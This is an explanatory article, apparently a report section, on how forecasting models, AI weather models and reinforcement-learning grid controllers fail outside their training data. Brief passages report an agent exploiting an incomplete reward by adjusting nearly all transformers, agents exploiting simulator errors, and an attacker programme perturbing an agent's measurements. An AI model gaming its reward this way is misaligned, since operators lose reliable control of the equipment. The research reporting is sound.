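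Errors in the pipe data can hide the pressure change from a leak. Suppose the pressure drops by 10 metres of water along a pipe, and a leak raises the flow by 1%. By the pipe formula that EPANET uses, the drop increases by about 0.19 metres. The unrecorded corrosion in the earlier EPANET example would make the true drop 5.1 metres larger than the model's, even without a leak. Comparing new readings with earlier ones from the same sensors removes most of this error, provided the network had no leaks when the earlier readings were taken. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) found that localisation became harder as sensor noise increased and easier as leaks grew. Its results were more stable when the researchers retrained the model after each detected leak, so that it treated known leaks as normal.

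None of these studies tested a localiser on confirmed leaks in a working utility's pipes. *‘Just One More Sensor is Enough’* (2024) describes its test leak of 6.38 cubic metres an hour as real, but the data came from BattLeDIM, a leak-finding competition set in a hypothetical town. A utility could test a localiser on its own network by opening a hydrant, metering the flow, and comparing the model's answer with the hydrant's position.

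## Forecasts of demand and weather outside the historical record

Grid operators can store little electricity, so they have to plan production in advance. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, describe demand forecasts, made from ten minutes to several years ahead, as the main input to this planning. Operators also estimate wind and solar output from weather forecasts, and utilities use storm forecasts to position repair crews before lines come down. Below a wind turbine's rated wind speed, its output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind speed forecast that is 10% too low makes the output estimate about 27% too low.

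A demand forecast that is 3,000 megawatts too low matters little on a mild day, when idle power stations can make up the difference. On the coldest evening in decades, nearly every available station is already running, and the same error may force the operator to cut off customers. A forecasting model also has the fewest past examples of such evenings. Errors in the weather forecast can add to the demand model's own errors. If each degree of cold adds 2,000 megawatts of demand and the weather forecast is 3 °C too warm, the demand forecast will be 6,000 megawatts too low even if the demand model is perfect.

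### Demand during the 2020 lockdowns

EDF, France's main electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for temperature, time of year and other inputs:

demand = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + ε

Here ε is random noise. The inputs also include the day of the week and demand a day and a week earlier. Obst and colleagues, who worked at EDF, report that such models usually had an average error of about 1% in France. In the first few weeks of the March 2020 lockdown, the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. For a demand of 60,000 megawatts, the error rose from about 600 to about 3,000 megawatts. In this example of concept shift, the weather and the calendar were unremarkable, but businesses had closed, and the daily pattern of weekday demand came to resemble a Saturday's.

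Because lockdown days resembled Saturdays, a simple remedy was to treat them as non-working days. Obst and colleagues cite an earlier model that did this and also adapted to recent data. It forecast demand significantly better than the French grid operator did.

Their own first method kept the shape of every curve and multiplied each by an adjustable factor. This left about ten numbers to update, few enough to estimate from several days of data. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, updated the factors after each observation. For a single factor whose curve has the value 1, the update is

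new factor = old factor + P / (P + σ²) × forecast error

where P is the variance that expresses uncertainty about the factor, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The fraction P / (P + σ²) is called the gain. If it stays at 0.05, about half of the original error remains after two weeks of daily updates. If it is 0.5, half remains after one day. A permanently high gain would make the model follow random fluctuations in normal times, so Obst and colleagues raised P once, on the date of the lockdown. The model adapted quickly at first and then more slowly as data accumulated.

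Their second method fine-tuned all the model's coefficients on the few days of new data. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. By assuming that French demand would change as Italian demand had, they could adjust the French model before France had any lockdown data. They report satisfactory forecasts from the first day, and accuracy close to the pre-pandemic level once the models had adapted. Combining several forecasts reduced the errors further.

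These results are somewhat better than an operator could expect in practice, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts and knew the date of the break from a government order. An operator would have no such date for a gradual change, such as households buying air conditioners over time.

### The Texas cold wave of February 2021

The error of demand forecasts for the February 2021 cold wave in Texas is harder to measure because the grid operator cut off millions of customers. The meters recorded only the electricity people received, which was less than they would have used. A model trained on those records without a correction would learn that demand falls in extreme cold.

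Researchers can score the weather forecasts for that storm, but they disagree on which models did best. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers, two of which cover it. In one, the AI model Aurora matched a US physics-based model a day ahead but did increasingly worse at longer lead times of up to seven days. In the other, the AI models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather outperformed the leading European physics-based model at several lead times. The two papers compared different models with different baselines, and a single storm cannot show which kind of model is generally better in severe cold.

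### General-purpose forecasting models

A time-series foundation model learns from many series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, and then forecasts a new series without training on it. This could help a utility that has few records of its own. But many of the public electricity datasets that researchers use to test these models are also in the models' training data.

*t0* (2026), which introduces one such model, describes a clear case. A guide to a popular forecasting library had compared eight foundation models on hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria in 2014. Most of these models had probably trained on the test data, because a collection used to train many public models contains the Victorian series twice. The developers of t0 therefore repeated the test on demand from 2024. The real series in their own training collection all end before 2022, so the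 new test is certain to be free of leakage for their model, though not for the others. They report that their model remained among the most accurate.

Removing exact copies of the test data from the training data may not be enough. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included a closely related series. A model trained on demand in New South Wales during a heatwave already has information about demand in neighbouring Victoria on the same days. In an earlier experiment cited by the paper, researchers trained a small model with and without such overlapping series, and the average error differed by about 12%.

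Leakage is also hard to find. *It's TIME* (2026) points out that a list of numbers has no readable meaning, so people cannot recognise a copied series as they might a copied paragraph. *TSFMAudit* (2026) adds that the same dataset often circulates under several names and versions.

Testing on data recorded after a model's release avoids leakage but makes the results harder to interpret. If the error is higher on 2025 data than on 2014 data, the model may have memorised the older series, or demand may have become harder to predict as more homes installed solar panels. To help separate these explanations, testers can run a baseline that cannot have memorised anything on both periods, such as one that repeats the demand from the same hour a week earlier. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar pair of datasets, one from a 2014 competition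 and one recorded in 2025, but for prices.

None of this tests a foundation model on an abrupt change like the lockdown. Testing on a year of ordinary demand mostly measures accuracy in ordinary conditions, even if every hour of it is new to the model.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Physics-based weather models forecast the weather using equations for air motion and heat transfer. AI weather models learn from records of past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. Messori and colleagues report that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most average scores. Record-breaking weather is a harder test because the AI models have no examples of it to learn from.

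In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a test by deleting strong storms from the training data. They used ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and FourCastNet, an AI model that needs relatively little computing power to train. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the tropics, pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponded roughly to Category 3–5 cyclones, and pressures below 970 hPa to Category 5. They trained five copies of the model on each of five versions of the data, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

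| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Followed the intensification fairly well, but too weak |
| A random 25%, keeping all strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

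Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in one day in 2023. Nearly all 255 forecasts from each of the first two versions of the model reached Category 5 strength. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to a moderate Category 3. The random deletion shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. When Sun and colleagues started forecasts from storms already stronger than any in its training data, the version trained without strong cyclones again predicted weakening.

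This was a silent failure, and ordinary scores did not reveal it either. The model trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The model did better when it could learn from strong storms in another ocean. When trained without western Pacific storms, it still matched the fully trained model on 3 of the 13 test storms there. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though some had equally low pressure, probably because they draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical storms draw theirs from heat released by condensing water.

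Learning from similar storms elsewhere could explain how two AI models forecast unprecedented rain in Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12-hour rainfall around the city peaked at 60 millimetres, compared with a maximum of 33 in the local training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, forecast the storm but predicted less than 33. The training data included similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker local storms. They did not retrain the models from scratch without the storms from elsewhere, which would have been a more direct test.

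FourCastNet is an older model, and the removal experiment covers only one type of extreme weather. The experiment's design is still unusually convincing because the researchers controlled exactly which storms were in the training data.

### Hurricane forecasts in operation

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The best-known model comes from Google DeepMind (2026), which reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

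WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks better than any other publicly available model, and its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

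In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

These successes do not contradict the failure in the removal experiment. Large-scale winds largely determine a cyclone's track, and those winds are not rare even when the storm is. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones could still predict the tracks of Category 5 storms. An operational model also has decades of strong storms in its training data, so an ordinary Category 5 hurricane is not new to it. The experiment suggests that such a model could fail on storms stronger than any in its training data, and a whole season may pass without one.

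If such a storm occurs, it may hardly affect a model's seasonal score. Suppose a model's intensity error is 10 knots for 19 storms and 60 knots for one unprecedented storm. Its average error is 12.5 knots, which is still lower than that of a model with an error of 13 knots for every storm.

Detailed tests show the same contrast between track and intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the European physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. On 41 storms from 2025, DeepMind's FGN model gave better probability forecasts of the storm's position than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases. But FGN and GenCast, another AI model, tended to underestimate peak winds, except at long lead times. The physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed within 10%.

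Peak wind affects how many of a utility's poles and lines will fall. WPLG Local 10 reports that the European centre's AI model forecast storm intensity less accurately in 2025 than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a statistical correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms, but so far it applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble.

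*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models in 2020–2024, but worse than them for the rare storms that turned suddenly.

Forecasts can also jump from one run to the next. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, but its forecasts moved back and forth much more than the official ones. The Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy for consistency because reversing an evacuation order is costly. A utility that moves hundreds of repair crews has a similar reason to prefer steady forecasts.

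### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models could forecast values beyond their training range. They counted a record whenever the weather at a location exceeded its extreme for that calendar month in 1979–2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, many of them from the same events at neighbouring locations.

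Most of the AI models were more accurate over all conditions than HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But HRES outperformed GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew much less.

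Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared newer AI models that produce ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2.

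Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison was unfair. The older AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 38 °C and 44 °C are equally likely and the record is 42 °C. The AI model would forecast the average, 41 °C, which is below the record, whereas a single physics-based run would forecast a new record half the time.

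Averaging can also increase the errors on records. On record temperatures in 2022, HRES had a much lower error than the average of the European centre's ensemble, although both come from the same physics-based system. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to HRES being a single run, which is not pulled towards the average, rather than to a better forecast. At least some of the AI models' larger errors may therefore come from averaging instead of poor extrapolation. However, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. Selecting cases this way does not favour models that predict extremes too often.

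The newer result depends partly on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European centre's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, but by a smaller margin. There, 50–52% of records exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

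For record heat, the newer AI ensembles therefore appear to be the better choice, at least over the range of records in that year. Many of those records were probably not entirely new to the models. A record for March may be an ordinary temperature for July, and other regions may have had similar weather. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, and they say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Messori and colleagues, who included only peer-reviewed papers, still found that physics-based models generally did better on record-breaking events.

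A utility can use both AI and physics-based models. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records, and a standard statistical correction reduced this to 9–16%, although the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. Messori and colleagues found that combining machine learning with physics-based forecasts gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements. During the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, one such combination cut temperature errors by 48% and wind speed errors by 29% over mountainous terrain. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models still need physics-based ones for most of their training data and starting conditions.

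The best forecast also depends on the decision it informs. Messori and colleagues describe a study that compared the economic value of forecasts from HRES and the European centre's AI model. HRES detected more of the extreme events, so it was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, as when a utility puts repair crews on standby. The AI model was more valuable where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms.

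## Controllers trained in simulation

A controller changes the system it controls. If it reroutes power, for example, it then has to manage the rerouted grid. The conditions it faces therefore depend partly on its own earlier actions, so a fixed set of test cases cannot fully reproduce them.

Developers often build such controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. Trial and error on a real grid could cause blackouts, so grid agents learn in simulators.

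### How an agent learns to run a grid

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how it works. Time advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives the grid's state, which includes the topology, the power on each line, and the output and demand at each substation. The agent chooses an action, then Grid2Op calculates the power flows and returns the next state and a reward. One full run is called an episode.

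The agent can switch lines on or off, change generators' output, use batteries, or split a substation. Each substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and consumers connect. Moving some of the lines to the second busbar splits one node of the network into two, which changes the routes power takes. Splitting a substation costs almost nothing, whereas changing generators' output is expensive.

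A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The episode ends early if any consumer or generator loses its connection.

The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later (just over eight hours) counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent can therefore learn to accept a small cost now to prevent an overload in the evening.

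An agent learns to maximise the reward as written, even if the developers left out something that matters. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents to correct voltages by adjusting 17 transformers. One agent, rewarded only for correct voltages, adjusted at least 16 of the 17 in 98% of test cases. After they added a large enough bonus for each transformer left alone, it never adjusted more than 11.

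### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE launched a series of competitions for agents that operate power grids in 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 edition attracted more than 300 participants. Each agent had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, each 2,016 steps long. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acts, and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for lower operating costs.

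In the robustness track, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, participants trained their agents on five generation mixes with 10–30% renewables, and the organisers tested them on other mixes within that range. A team from Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. Since a completed week scores at least 80, even the winning agents must have failed in some weeks. The adaptability track also didn't test extrapolation beyond the training range, for example to a grid with 50% renewables.

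Programs that used no machine learning also did well. van der Sar and colleagues report that the second-placed entry in 2022 searched through a list of 314 topology changes by brute force. The third-placed entry picked the best of 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions, combined with changes in generation. Such a search is therefore a natural baseline for a learned agent. The learned agents also relied on simulation. In 2020, all of the top ten teams in both tracks simulated actions before choosing one.

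The main advantage of learning is speed. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compared a learned agent with an exhaustive search on a grid of 36 substations. The agent earned 95% of the search's reward and took about a thousandth of a second per step. But the search took only 0.18 seconds per step on average, which is fast enough when steps are five minutes apart. Speed matters more on larger grids, or if the program has to check every action against every possible outage.

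The 2022 winner combined learning and search using AlphaZero, a method developed for board games. The controller simulates branching sequences of actions to find those that keep the grid running longest, and trains a neural network on the results. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reports a detailed test of this approach on a 14-bus grid, with episodes of four weeks, or 8,064 steps.

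| Agent | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| Best agent without a search tree | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero with its original reward | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero with 1 point for each step survived | 98.4% |

The simple reward worked better than elaborate ones. With a reward that combined four goals, including low costs and spare line capacity, AlphaZero survived only about 56% of the episode.

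These results are slightly optimistic because, for the last three agents, Zetto and colleagues averaged the best result from each training run. The test episodes used new patterns of demand and generation, but the same grid as in training.

The 14-bus grid is also fairly easy to run. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent on a single well-chosen scenario. The agent then ran the grid successfully for a week in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. According to van der Sar and colleagues, it needed only a few different topologies and acted at just three substations.

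A trained agent can usually run on only one grid, because an action such as "move line 12 to the second busbar at substation 7" means nothing on a grid with different lines. Dogoulis and Cordy report that an agent adapted from the 2023 winner cannot run on another grid unless its developers generate a new list of actions, which takes a huge amount of computation.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of a faultless week is then

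0.999²⁰¹⁶ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. The chance of four faultless weeks in a row is about 0.03%. An agent that is 99.9% accurate on single decisions will therefore make at least one mistake in most weeks.

One mistake may also make others more likely, because a wrong action can put the grid in a state that rarely occurred in training, where the agent's next choice is less reliable. The agent in this example makes about two wrong choices a week on average if it always recovers at once, but about 1,150 if every choice after the first mistake is also wrong.

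de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, provide some evidence of this problem. They used imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to copy an expert's choices. The experts here were slower programs that simulate many actions and pick the best. While every substation was in its normal arrangement, the best type of network matched the expert in 95% of test cases. With at least one substation split, it matched in only 64%. The agent's own actions can therefore lead it into states where it copies the expert less well. Part of the drop may be harmless, because several actions often work about equally well in such states.

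Training on the expert's episodes alone leaves out states that the agent reaches only by making mistakes. De Jong and colleagues recommend DAgger for future work. This method lets the agent act, records the states it reaches, and adds the expert's choice in each state to the training data.

Developers can also reduce the number of decisions an agent makes. Many agents act only when the load on a power line reaches a threshold, typically 97% or 98% of its capacity. If only 50 steps in a week require a decision, an agent that makes one error per 1,000 decisions has a 95% chance of completing the week without an error.

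### Outages missing from the training data

De Jong and colleagues studied how agents cope with changed topologies. They trained neural networks on the intact 14-bus grid and on six versions of it, each with one line out of service, then tested them with either of two other lines out. They compared graph neural networks, which receive the grid's connections as a graph, with an ordinary network that receives all the measurements as one long list. As a reference, they also trained graph networks on the two new outages.

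| Network | Matched the expert, familiar grids | Matched the expert, new outages | Days completed, new outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% |
| Graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% |
| Graph, trained on the new outages | – | 80.7% | 92.7% |

The ordinary network lost more than half of its accuracy but still completed 84% of the simulated days, compared with 54% for an agent that never acted. de Jong and colleagues suggest that the wrong choices did so little damage because more than one action would often work and many of the errors fell on a few difficult days. Accuracy on single decisions is a poor guide to how long an agent can keep a grid running, because an agent can often differ from the expert without harm, but one bad choice at a critical moment can end the episode.

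The agent also did better when it simulated each action first and did nothing if the action would worsen an overload. With this safeguard, the ordinary network completed 87.9% of days with new outages and the graph network 91.5%. Handing control to the best expert program whenever a line was overloaded raised these figures to 94.5% and 95.4%, compared with 93.1% for the expert alone. The graph networks trained on the new outages reached 98.5% with the same help, so the safeguards did not fully make up for the missing training data.

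The test covers only two new outages on a small grid. It is still useful because readers can compare results for single decisions with results for whole days on the same outages.

### Wrong measurements

An agent may also receive wrong measurements when a sensor fails or an intruder alters its data. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure robustness. For agents that relieve overloaded lines, *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes measures of robustness and of resilience, the ability to adapt to a disturbance and recover from it.

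They took a trained agent for the 14-bus grid and changed the measurements it received, leaving the simulated grid itself unaltered. They used three programs to make the changes:

- The random program imitates faulty equipment. It sets a measurement to zero or multiplies it by a random factor, and each fault lasts about half an hour on average.
- The gradient program alters the measurements at every step, by up to 10%, to make the agent's preferred action look worse. An earlier study had found that the grid's usual data checks miss changes of this size.
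- The trained program uses reinforcement learning to find out when and how to interfere. It can make changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three values with zero or a very large number.

Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness by recording the total reward, the number of steps before the grid failed, the reward per action, and how often and how much the agent's choices changed. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps.

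The agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time with the random and gradient programs, except when the random program introduced a new fault at every step. With the trained program, both measures fell below 30%. The trained program changed about 53 of the agent's choices per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the heaviest random faults, so its greater effect probably came partly from better timing. An operator who tested the agent only with random faults would have missed this weakness. However, a simple check for implausible values might catch some of the trained program's changes, such as very large numbers.

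The resilience measures were how far the reward fell, how long it took to reach its lowest point, and how long it took to recover from there. In one episode with the gradient program, the reward declined for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours).

The resilience measures can mislead on their own. The trained program caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, 0.38 compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the others, although it did by far the most damage. Once a grid has failed, there are no more drops to count, so these figures need to appear alongside the survival time.

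### The simulation gap

The simulation gap, which limited GENCO's accuracy on Hydro-Québec's real operating records, can do more harm in reinforcement learning. An agent tries huge numbers of actions and keeps those that earn the most reward, including any that earn it only because the simulator is wrong.

*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) gives the example of simulators that ignore energy losses in batteries. Suppose an agent can buy a megawatt-hour for €50 and sell it later for €53. In a simulator without losses, each cycle earns €3, so the agent learns to use the battery constantly. If the real battery returns only 90% of the energy, the sale brings in €47.70 and each cycle loses €2.30. The agent may perform perfectly in every simulated test because the tests contain the same error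 as the training. The paper also mentions random noise and bias in the sensors that measure a battery's charge.

Simulators also leave out whole tasks. In the competitions, Grid2Op itself controlled the voltages and balanced supply with demand. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without learning to handle the voltage problems that contributed to the Iberian blackout.

Timing can differ between simulation and real operation too. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists delays in sensors, communication and computing as an obstacle to real-world use, because a command may arrive too late to work. Some emergency controls must respond within 100–300 milliseconds. Equipment can also wear out or fail to carry out a command exactly.

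Errors in the simulator do not always matter much, however. Shi and colleagues trained voltage-control agents on deliberately inaccurate models of a 200-bus grid and tested them on the accurate version. Even with random errors of up to 20% in the impedance of every line, the agents usually corrected the voltages in a single step. The errors mainly affected a secondary goal, reducing power losses.

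In another test, they trained an agent on ISO New England's grid model with 20 outages of one or two lines, then tested it on 10 new outages. It corrected the voltages in one step in all 5,000 test scenarios. AI World's *Where the grid stops being a benchmark* (2026) cites this paper as showing that agents "degraded sharply" once the real network changed, but the paper reports no such result, and all of its tests were simulations.

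This success is plausible because an episode ends as soon as the voltages are back within limits, so errors have little time to accumulate. Changing a generator's voltage setting also tends to push nearby voltages in the same direction even if the line data are somewhat wrong. Shi and colleagues did not compare the agents with an established voltage-control method, so the results don't show whether a grid operator would gain anything from using them.

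### Randomised simulators and training opponents

If developers don't know the real system's exact properties, they can vary the simulator's settings at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. For the battery, they might draw an efficiency between 80% and 95% for each episode. Constant trading would then lose money in training as well, so the agent would learn to trade only when the price difference is large enough. The method works only for properties developers think to vary, and a very wide range can make the agent too cautious.

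There is little evidence about domain randomization for grid control. Mahajan and Chaudhuri's student report for a Stanford course, *RL & Domain Randomization for Volt-VAR Control in Electricity Distribution Grids*, found that voltage controllers trained this way were significantly more robust to an inaccurate grid model than those using ordinary reinforcement learning or classical methods. A related technique, randomly changing line properties, improved CANOS-PF's transfer to a larger grid, which gives some further reason to expect a benefit.

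Developers can also train an agent against an opponent that causes failures. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent used in the 2020 robustness track. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. It was more likely to choose lines carrying more power than usual. This randomness made it harder for agents to learn the opponent's habits instead of preparing for outages in general. For the 2021 competition, the organisers also varied the number of attacks from day to day, as *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) explains.

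Omnes and colleagues ran agents from the robustness track and from an earlier competition, which had no opponent, under both sets of conditions.

| Agent | Score without an opponent | Score with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness track, 1st place | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Robustness track, 2nd place | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Robustness track, 3rd place | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| Earlier competition | 58.2 | 19.1 |

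The agents from the robustness track lost between 14% and 39% of their scores when the opponent was active, while the earlier agent lost 67%. They also outscored the earlier agent when there was no opponent, so their robustness did not come with worse performance in ordinary conditions. Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent from the earlier competition. The robustness track also let agents change generators' output, which the earlier competition did not, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference.

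They then measured how well agents had prepared for an outage, using a test modelled on the N-1 rule. At each step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether any other line would overload, giving the most weight to the worst cases. The winning agent was clearly the best prepared. The second-placed agent was mostly no better than a simple baseline, despite its good competition score. It may have earned that score by reacting after an outage, which this measure does not count.

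The opponent could attack only the ten lines that were already due for maintenance, so the agents had trained with each of those lines disconnected. A harder test would disconnect lines that never failed in training, as de Jong and colleagues did.

### Controllers on live equipment

Agents have controlled real equipment in several industries. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* collects the public cases:

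| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Cooling at two commercial sites (Google and DeepMind) | Energy savings of about 9% and 13% |
| Cooling at small data centres (TELUS) | Nearly 12% less electricity a year |
| Heating and cooling in a 15,000 m² building in Northern Europe | 54% lower spending |
| Combustion in four coal-fired power stations in China | Efficiency gains of up to 0.52% |
| Four gas turbines (DEWA and Siemens Energy) | Potential for lower nitrogen oxide emissions and less seasonal retuning |

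The agents controlling the Northern European building transferred successfully from a simulator. Their developers adjusted a model of the building to match real energy data and trained the agents in it before giving them control of the building. The coal plant controller, DeepThermal, learned from one to two years of the plants' operating records, which include real delays and sensor errors. But its live experiments lasted only 60–90 minutes, so they don't show how it handles changes over a season.

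These systems also had safeguards. In Google's data centres, an earlier DeepMind system proposed cooling settings every five minutes, and the local control system checked them before applying them. The review describes the uses so far as low-risk and small-scale, and none of its examples involves an agent controlling a transmission grid. It advises against using reinforcement learning for central grid dispatch or for the relays that isolate faults within milliseconds, because an agent can still occasionally break a safety limit.

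A more cautious option for grids is to let the agent only recommend actions. Tjhay and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a dispatcher receives a proposed action, its predicted effect and the agent's confidence. The dispatcher can accept the proposal, ask for an explanation, or use power flow software to look for another action.

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a recommendation tool, GridOptions, which suggests topology changes a day ahead for a section of the grid with eight substations. De Jong and colleagues, two of whom work at TenneT, report that even simple topology changes could reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. GridOptions uses fast power flow calculations instead of a learned agent, but its developers have proposed using machine learning to make it fast enough for wider use.

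A dispatcher who simulates a recommendation before accepting it can catch an action that would overload a line. This check is less likely to catch errors caused by the simulation gap, because the dispatcher's software may contain the same wrong line data as the agent's simulator. Dispatchers also have the least time to run the check when several lines are overloaded at once. Tests of the agent alone therefore do not show how well the agent and dispatcher would work together in an emergency.

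## Language models used by infrastructure operators

Besides accepting or rejecting proposed switching actions, dispatchers look up procedures, work out what a burst of alarms means and run power flow studies. Researchers are trying to give parts of this work to large language models, which learn to predict text by training on much of the public internet and can then answer questions on almost any subject. A language-model agent is such a model connected to software tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next command.

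### Studies, alarms and advice

In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), an agent must carry out a complete grid study. It inspects a grid model, calls simulators, screens contingencies, proposes permitted remedies, checks them and writes a report with its evidence. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) uses agents to assess requests to connect new equipment to a grid. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a language model that advises staff in a transmission control room.

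Language models can also explain alarms. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), a separate detector decides whether an industrial plant is behaving abnormally, and the language model only writes an interpretation from a summary of the detector's records. Because it relies on that summary, it could write a convincing explanation of a false alarm.

### Questions about grid equipment

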